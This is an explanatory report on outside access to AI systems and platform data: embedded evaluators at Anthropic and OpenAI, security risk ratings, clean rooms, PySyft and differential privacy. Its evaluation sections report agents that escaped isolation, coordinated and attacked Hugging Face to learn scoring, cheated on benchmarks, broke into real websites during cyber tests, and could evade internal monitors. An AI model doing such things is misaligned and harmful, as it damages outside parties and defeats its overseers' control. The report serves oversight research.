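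Apollo therefore asks for access to activations as well as the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Some companies can also suppress a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test, so that it behaves as if the situation were real, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its general principle is that outsiders should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

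Apollo runs such tests commercially and would benefit from these changes, but the experiments support its main point. They don't establish its stronger claim that evaluators must assume test recognition materially affects every black-box result. According to OpenAI's system card, when Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not drop. In another of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Suppressing test recognition also alters the model, so some of the misbehaviour that follows may come from the alteration and never occur in the version customers use.

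### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Parity also depends on which models outsiders can use. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the companies. The author expects the gap to come mainly from models that companies never release and from delays in releasing others. Safeguards, prices, usage limits and the lack of fine-tuning would add to it.

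The lag matters more if AI speeds up AI research. The essay uses a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast by February 2029, while outsiders with a model three months older work only nine times as fast. These numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work. But they illustrate how a constant delay could leave outside researchers further and further behind.

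The author did not expect safeguards to be a large part of the problem, but several people who replied disagreed. One reported that cybersecurity filters had become a huge obstacle to research on controlling AI systems. Another, who works at METR, wrote that always having to test Anthropic's Fable model with its safeguards on would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well the model does AI research. A third noted that OpenAI and Anthropic let vetted outsiders apply for fewer cybersecurity restrictions, but recalled no equivalent for AI research. Outsiders also can't easily measure the gap in access, because evaluators don't always disclose what special access they have. Some contributors defended keeping these arrangements private, since disclosure could attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the companies for the same terms.

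Even a test that ends before a model's public release may come too late to prevent damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it broadly among its own staff.

### The security case for limits

Companies have reasons not to close the gap completely. Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its central matrix rates how far each type of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of the matrix.

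| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

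Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, while queries and test results are among the least dangerous. They still rate queries "high" for the risk of getting past safeguards, but every paying customer can send queries, so this is a weak reason to restrict a handful of vetted evaluators. The ratings for internals are a stronger argument for caution. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

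The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. Most of the real incidents in the report did not involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An interface prevents that kind of leak because the researchers never hold the weights.

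Many of the recommended protections are routine, such as passwords that expire when the test ends and access only to what the task requires. But Hurel and colleagues also want companies to log and review evaluators' sessions, which would help catch a thief but would also show the company the test questions. This could conflict with the Code of Practice, which bars companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Recording only who connected and when would protect the questions but make misuse harder to spot.

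The matrix focuses on people who misuse or mishandle access, but in July 2026 the models themselves caused the problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. AISI had given agents internet access and switched off cybersecurity filters to measure what the agents could do. It identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations.

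The other partner was Irregular, a security company. It had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The made-up target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Meta disclosed a similar case that August, also after an outside tester's configuration error, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

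OpenAI responded by reviewing its approach to outside testing. The review covers how it identifies high-risk tests, when it agrees to internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. The announcement did not impose new restrictions. If the review leads OpenAI to share fewer versions with reduced safeguards, evaluators will have less access to the only versions that show what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals. In the two incidents, AISI had not told its agents how they could and could not use the internet, and Irregular had not checked that its test was offline. Clearer instructions and better isolation would address these causes without changing which models evaluators receive.

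## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator who tests a model through an interface learns about the model, but little about the company that runs it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices and on its laptops, and examine its internal systems, staff and records. The most detailed account of how this could work is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They want evaluators to have about the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. AI companies have promised this "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI has not delivered it.

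### What nobody saw at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these attacked Hugging Face over several days, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026).

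A pre-release test would not have caught this attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it would not have gone to outside testers in the usual way. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR's June evaluation had already shown to cheat, but the attack also depended on hundreds of agents running for days and sharing what they learned.

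There had been earlier signs in training, where agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, as OpenAI later disclosed. Someone reading the training records might have noticed this, but it was not visible in tests of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this its main argument against testing only the final checkpoint.

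A final checkpoint can look safer than an earlier one. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's rate of mentioning being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. If the rate falls again before release, outsiders face the same puzzle as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but without knowing that the rate had been higher. Training mistakes can mislead outsiders too. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, and an outsider reading its chain of thought would not know to trust it less.

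Outsiders also can't see how well a company supervises its agents. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. The figure may well have been accurate, but outsiders could not tell from it where the missed traffic was. Detection is also only useful if somebody reviews the alarm in time, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its own monitoring. Anthropic's models also got into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the company did not notice at first.

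Embedding also benefits companies. Remote access to a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet to an evaluator whose network may be insecure. An evaluator using a company laptop in a supervised room can see more with less risk of a leak. An evaluator who finds a weakness early may also save the company money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

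### The first three assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, to see whether an agent could misbehave without setting off an alarm. The exercise uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day.

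METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for embedding evaluators, because a remote tester working on a replica of the system could easily have missed the weakness. Still, one person in three weeks covered only part of the monitoring, and METR did not report any test of whether staff handled alarms properly. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

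The second assessment covered the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. The three would try to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The plan was for two days on site, but the investigators spent six, over three visits ending on 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

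The extra days changed the report considerably. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in. They could learn a lot about the attackers from this sample, but less about the other agents. After they pointed this out, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents attacked anything. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they also learned that a recurring term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was actually an agent's name.

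Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents to conduct a thorough investigation of this kind. Wijk and colleagues had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but without the main model they could not test an explanation by changing the circumstances and running the agents again. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests mostly on what the agents wrote at the time.

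Even with access to the transcripts, the three investigators could not read them all, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

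OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Readers got a detailed account of what the agents did but little help in judging whether something similar could happen again.

A third assessment did look at safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, who had deep access to the monitoring system OpenAI was using as of 21 July. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier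 model misalignment* (October 2026), the company now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

### The pledges, and what Anthropic did next

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the race towards superintelligence. He also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how Anthropic trains them. They would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do the same, but said Anthropic would start without waiting for the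 others.

Sam Altman made his own pledge of "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft then expressed what Charnock and colleagues call general support, which falls short of a commitment. Charnock and colleagues describe embedded assessments only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Google also joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in answering a detailed METR questionnaire about internal AI use and monitoring, and let METR publish the resulting report in May 2026 without needing the company's approval. A questionnaire can reveal facts that are not in public documents, but METR could not use one to test Google's monitoring.

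Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. This investment could greatly help a field with very few qualified evaluators. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent of the industry than a non-profit evaluator would be. Anthropic notes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see.

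In October, a METR team began working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

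Two METR reports on Anthropic followed within three weeks. The first, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), came out five days after the announcement, so the new arrangement probably contributed little to it. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This conclusion therefore becomes less reassuring as the models improve.

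METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the report describes Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation of the practice. Nobody could measure this speed-up by testing a model through an interface, because it depends on what Anthropic's researchers and agents get done. An outside estimate also helps because an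 AI company has reasons to overstate the speed-up to investors and understate it to regulators.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table draws on the evaluators' published terms and on excerpts from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

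| Evaluator | Question | Length | Material | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would the safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | At first, selected models and checkpoints, related training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
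| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | No length stated; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | No specific terms stated |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | Six weeks from early December | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | A point of contact; the published terms list no interviews |
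| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | No length stated | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings |

The questions are good. Transluce's, for example, addresses a problem that has already occurred at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not flagged it as severely misaligned. If OpenAI's tests miss similar problems, a good score on them means little, and checking for this requires access to the tests.

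The four pilots differ in how well the evaluators' access suits the questions they are trying to answer. METR can look at only one training run, but it sets its own priorities and can keep revising its searches and experiments, so it should be able to say something definite about that run. Apollo has taken on much broader claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To support that claim, an evaluator needs records of nearly all internal use.

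Goodfire's work is the hardest to call an independent assessment, because its main readers are the researchers whose models it examines. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, and its methods could make OpenAI's models safer.

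### Is this employee-like access?

Evaluators have been careful not to claim that they have the same access as employees. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

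Her objection concerns both convenience and what evaluators can learn. As with Meta's cross-check programme, outsiders can't ask about something they don't know exists, and conversations with staff are one of the main ways to find out. Employees sometimes tell visitors about worries they have not raised with management, but they are less likely to do so if they have to wait while the evaluator informs OpenAI.

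OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list and request official statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

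OpenAI's argument that a pilot can grow has some merit. The Hugging Face investigation grew from two days and a few hundred transcripts to six days and about 1,300, and Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But this argument defends the pilots as a first step, and Altman did not pledge a first step. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention the pledge. He welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

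The dispute intensified on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could report its findings on that part of training but would have little basis for judging the other claims it set out to assess. Its agreement does allow it to explain the limits of its work publicly.

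Critics of Anthropic's arrangement have focused less on its scope than on the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

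METR's October review is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't control its evaluators, since it called the company's report far from adequate. But Gyges's point about power doesn't depend on METR being afraid to criticize Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR can publish criticism of Anthropic but can't order the company to act on it.

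### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues reduce the design of an embedded assessment to seven questions, drawn from earlier AI evaluations and from inspections in industries such as nuclear power and banking.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. The first assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI covered monitoring, and the November pilots mostly cover alignment. Charnock and colleagues knew of no assessment that had tested the security controls. That gap is awkward because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped the environment meant to contain them. Companies have an understandable reason for caution, since a description of how they contain their agents would be useful to an attacker.

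Evaluators can test systems directly, talk to staff and read documents, and each source helps to check the others. For example, a company's policy may require reviewers to look at every serious alarm, but evaluators may find a backlog in the logs and learn the reason from staff. METR's March assessment relied heavily on direct testing, while the Hugging Face investigation relied on transcripts and interviews, with no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Evaluators with only one or two of these sources have to take more of the company's account on trust. The presence of evaluators can also change what they see, for instance if employees move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't read.

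An assessment can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or have no end date. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but it means setting a deadline before the evaluators know what they will find. OpenAI dealt with this by inviting Wijk and colleagues back twice, which worked because OpenAI was willing. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because AI companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Amodei has promised continuous assessment, and it has precedents in the US, where the nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant and the main bank regulator has a permanent presence at the largest banks.

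People who work in the same building for years may become reluctant to criticise each other. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would waste the knowledge they had built up, and there are few people to rotate. Having off-site colleagues review the findings is a less demanding safeguard.

When assessments are not continuous, companies have so far mostly chosen the timing case by case, which lets them invite evaluators when they expect good news. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives them time to prepare. Reviews can also follow automatically from events such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, but often only the company knows that such an event has occurred, and sometimes even the company doesn't. OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face attack as it happened, so a rule requiring a review after every incident would not have triggered one until OpenAI found out.

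Unannounced visits would let evaluators see the company on an ordinary day. Inspectors already make them in food hygiene, drug manufacturing and nuclear safeguards. Unannounced visits would be hard to combine with arrangements like Transluce's, in which OpenAI approves the visiting staff and supplies their devices in advance.

The fifth question concerns the terms of the agreement, especially who decides on requests for further access. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Charnock and colleagues would instead require the company to grant any relevant request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell the evaluator. The difference may be small for an obviously important document, but it matters more for a request based on a hunch, which an evaluator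 may find hard to justify in advance.

The terms also have to cover what evaluators remember when they leave. Waiting periods before they can join a competitor would reduce the risk, and some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year bar on working for banks they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a threat to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. Disclosure in lawsuits is harder to guard against. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI company might reasonably worry that an evaluator's notes would also have to be handed over.

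Publication arrangements range from complete silence to a detailed report, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The agreements with METR, Apollo and Transluce all provide for public reports, which the company has some right to redact. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, a category that included the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

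Evaluators need to know whom to tell if they find something serious and the company does not act. METR's account of its March assessment describes no formal procedure, and none was needed for the weakness that Anthropic fixed within a day. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it take disputes about access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues propose adding a government body for the most serious unresolved cases. They expect this to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, because a company may not want to host evaluators who could report it to the authorities.

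## Sandboxed research environments

In a sandboxed research environment, also called a clean room, researchers send their code to the data rather than going to the company as embedded evaluators do. The data stays on servers that the company or a partner controls, the code runs there, and only checked results leave. The company doesn't have to hand over a copy of millions of posts that could later leak.

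Platforms use clean rooms much more than AI developers do, and researchers have depended on clean rooms more since older routes closed. Twitter withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Several of the largest platforms now use clean rooms to meet part of their duty to researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act.

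### One study in TikTok's clean room

University researchers can apply for TikTok's research API, which returns individual records. Non-profits outside universities get the Virtual Compute Environment, TikTok's clean room. A non-profit in Berlin, for example, would use the clean room to study whether German TikTok videos promoting extreme diets drew more views this year than last.

To qualify for access, a non-profit has to meet the conditions in TikTok's *Research Tools*, which include relevant expertise, independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding and evidence of an ethical review. It also has to show that its study needs the data it asks for. Non-profits in the EU can apply, and TikTok is testing the service with some in the US, the UK and a few other countries. In Brazil, both universities and non-profits can apply, but only to study young people's safety online. TikTok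 says it usually answers within four weeks.

After approval, the lead researcher logs in and writes Python code. She can filter videos by eleven fields, including hashtag, region, date and number of views. At this stage she sees only a random sample of the matching records, which lets her learn what the data look like and test her code. TikTok's *Getting Started* guide, updated in November 2026, gives the daily limit as 5,000 records in one place and 100,000 in another.

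She then submits the script, which runs on all of TikTok's public data. TikTok checks that the results contain no information about individuals and emails her a link to download them. Averages, regression coefficients and word clouds are acceptable, but a list of the 50 most viewed videos would not be. If average views have doubled, she can't open the videos to see whether they promote extreme diets or warn against them. She would have to submit another script with a statistic that separates the two.

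KInIT, a Slovak research institute, asked for access to TikTok's API and, after rejections and appeals, received access to the clean room instead. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* reports that TikTok's manual review of scripts takes days or weeks and that the environment provides no error logs. A small coding mistake can therefore delay a study as much as a real change to it. The sample also reportedly covers only creators with at least 25,000 followers, a limit that does not appear in TikTok's current guide.

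Delays matter most when researchers are studying short events. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International got access in January 2025 and explored whether it could use the environment to monitor the run-up to Germany's election that February. In *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion*, published by Tech Policy Press, the group and AI Forensics, another non-profit, called both the clean room and the API "dysfunctional and restrictive".

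### Meta's Content Library

Meta's Content Library lets researchers examine individual posts in an archive of public material from Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels. As of April 2026, it covers personal accounts on Facebook and Instagram that are verified or have at least 100 followers, according to Meta. Researchers can search it through a website or write their own queries for the API, which offers more than 100 data fields and returns up to 100,000 results per query. The API does not cover Threads.

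Applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit that does research as a core activity, so a reporter at a commercial newspaper doesn't qualify. CASD, a French centre for secure data access, has reviewed proposals since December 2025. Its review usually takes two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing can take another two to three weeks, according to the company's application guide. Approval lasts two years.

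Anyone who wants the API then has to choose between two clean rooms. Meta runs one, the Secure Research Environment. The other belongs to SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive, which also holds data from the 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In either one, researchers can read posts on screen but can't take the raw data away.

Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares Meta's own environment with SOMAR's. Meta's is free, but its automatic export covers only code, charts and images, not tables or summary statistics. Meta expected to add a review service for exports in early 2026. SOMAR's staff review each export request by hand and can release tables and statistics too. In early 2026 SOMAR introduced fees, which it says pay for computing, storage, security and staff (SOMAR, 2026). A new team that used the enclave throughout its two years of access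 would pay $9,904.

| | Meta's Secure Research Environment | SOMAR's enclave | TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews applications | CASD, then Meta | CASD, then Meta; SOMAR handles onboarding | TikTok |
| Usual wait | 4 to 6 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks, plus onboarding | About 4 weeks |
| What the researcher sees while working | Individual public posts | Individual public posts | A random sample of records |
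| What can leave | Code, charts and images | Code, charts, tables and summary statistics, after review | Aggregated results, after review |
| Fee | None | $1,000 to start, then $371 a month | None published |

Meta does not ask to see manuscripts before publication, which makes its terms better than those of many AI evaluations. But published results can be hard to check. On the first of every month, Meta deletes the saved output and local files from researchers' notebooks in its own environment, so that researchers don't keep posts that users have since removed. SOMAR's users have to delete removed posts every 180 days. Projects on systemic risks in the EU are exempt from both rules. For other projects, if a reviewer asks for another calculation a year later, the result may be based on different posts.

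### Remote execution

Remote execution lets a researcher study a company's data without seeing it, whereas a clean room like Meta's shows her real posts. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, built PySyft for this purpose. The company loads its data onto its own server and gives the researcher mock data with the same structure but invented contents. She uses the mock data to write her code, then submits the code with an explanation. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and she receives the result.

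The main test of this method on platforms came out of the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online. Governments and companies had not worked out how outsiders could study recommendation systems without seeing users' data or trade secrets. In September 2022, Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron announced the Call's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter that would work with OpenMined. OpenMined puts Microsoft's pledge at $500,000.

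By the end of the first phase in November 2023, OpenMined had installed the software at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Four outside researchers used it to query logs of how users had interacted with recommendations. The first researcher produced basic statistics about both datasets, which the others needed to plan their own studies.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one of these studies. The researchers proposed comparing Dailymotion's data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video with scores for how sexually suggestive the videos were. Dailymotion reviewed the question and the code, then let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure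 & Private Auditing*, another analysis found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

These findings are real but fairly mild, and they come from data the researchers would not otherwise have reached. A video site may concentrate its recommendations for harmless reasons, and neither result concerns the terrorist material that led to the Call. The trial was better evidence that the method works than that companies would let researchers use it on a question whose answer might embarrass them.

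OpenMined draws a much stronger conclusion in its case study for the British government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, which states that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The same document says the software was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The company could also refuse any question in every deployment that Beers and Toner knew of, and software can't remove that barrier. They therefore want legislation that would require companies to accept important research that the companies would rather decline.

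Beers and Toner also point out that AI companies could use the same setup to let outsiders study how chatbots behave with real users. An outsider could ask, for example, how often long conversations turn to self-harm, without reading the conversations.

### How noise protects people in the data

Aggregate statistics can reveal private information about an individual. If a company reports that 412 users in a town discussed self-harm, and then reports 411 after one person closes her account, anyone who knows she left can infer that she was one of them. Reviewers might miss this because each number looks harmless on its own.

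Differential privacy deals with the problem by adding random noise to each answer. The Christchurch Call researchers received their results this way. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105, so anyone who sees the result can learn little about whether a particular person is in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

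One person can change a count of people by at most 1, and this maximum is called the count's sensitivity. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, which here is 1/0.1 = 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14.

An error of 14 is about 0.14% of a true count of 10,000, which is too small to matter in almost any study, but it is 71% of a true count of 20. About 95% of the time the noise lies between −30 and +30, so for a true count of 20 the company might report anything from −10 to 50. In that case, the reported count has a 7% chance of being negative.

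This is a problem for safety research because serious harms are often rare. Noise that barely affects a study of what most teenagers watch could ruin a study of the few whom a recommendation system harms. Raising ε to 1 would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 and make the count of 20 usable, but it would protect the people in it less.

Researchers can't average out the noise by repeating a question, because each answer uses up part of a privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a total budget of 1 allows ten counts at ε = 0.1. Getting 100 counts would mean asking each at ε = 0.01, where the standard deviation of the noise is about 141. In the Christchurch Call trial, the company that owned the data set the budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically. A company that sets the budget decides how precisely outsiders can measure its effects, even if it approves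 every question.

### Hiding the tests as well as the model

AI evaluators need to hide their tests from the company, which could otherwise train a model to pass them, and the company needs to hide its model from the evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues call this mutual privacy and argue that existing methods protect the evaluator particularly poorly.

One answer is a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The tests run on the model inside the enclave. Before sending anything, each party requests a signed fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into it. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint doesn't match the expected one, and the parties don't send their data.

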